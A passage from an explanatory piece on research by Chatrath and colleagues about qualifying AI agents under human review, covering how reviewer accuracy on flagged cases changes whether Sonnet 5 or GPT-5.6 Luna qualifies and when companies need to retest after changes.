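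The results also depend on the reviewers' accuracy. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got only 68% of the flagged cases right, while GPT-5.6 Luna would qualify only if they got at least 89% right. Flagged cases may be harder than average, so a company should measure its reviewers' accuracy on those cases before relying on either figure. It can do this during full review, when staff check every answer anyway.

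Chatrath and colleagues also specify what a company should repeat after a change. If only the target or the cost of review changes, it can recalculate the threshold from existing records. If the definition of a correct answer changes, it can often grade the saved runs again. A significant change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases it receives requires new runs and a new qualification. A company whose supplier updates the model every few months should therefore budget for repeated testing or keep using the tested version as long as the supplier allows.
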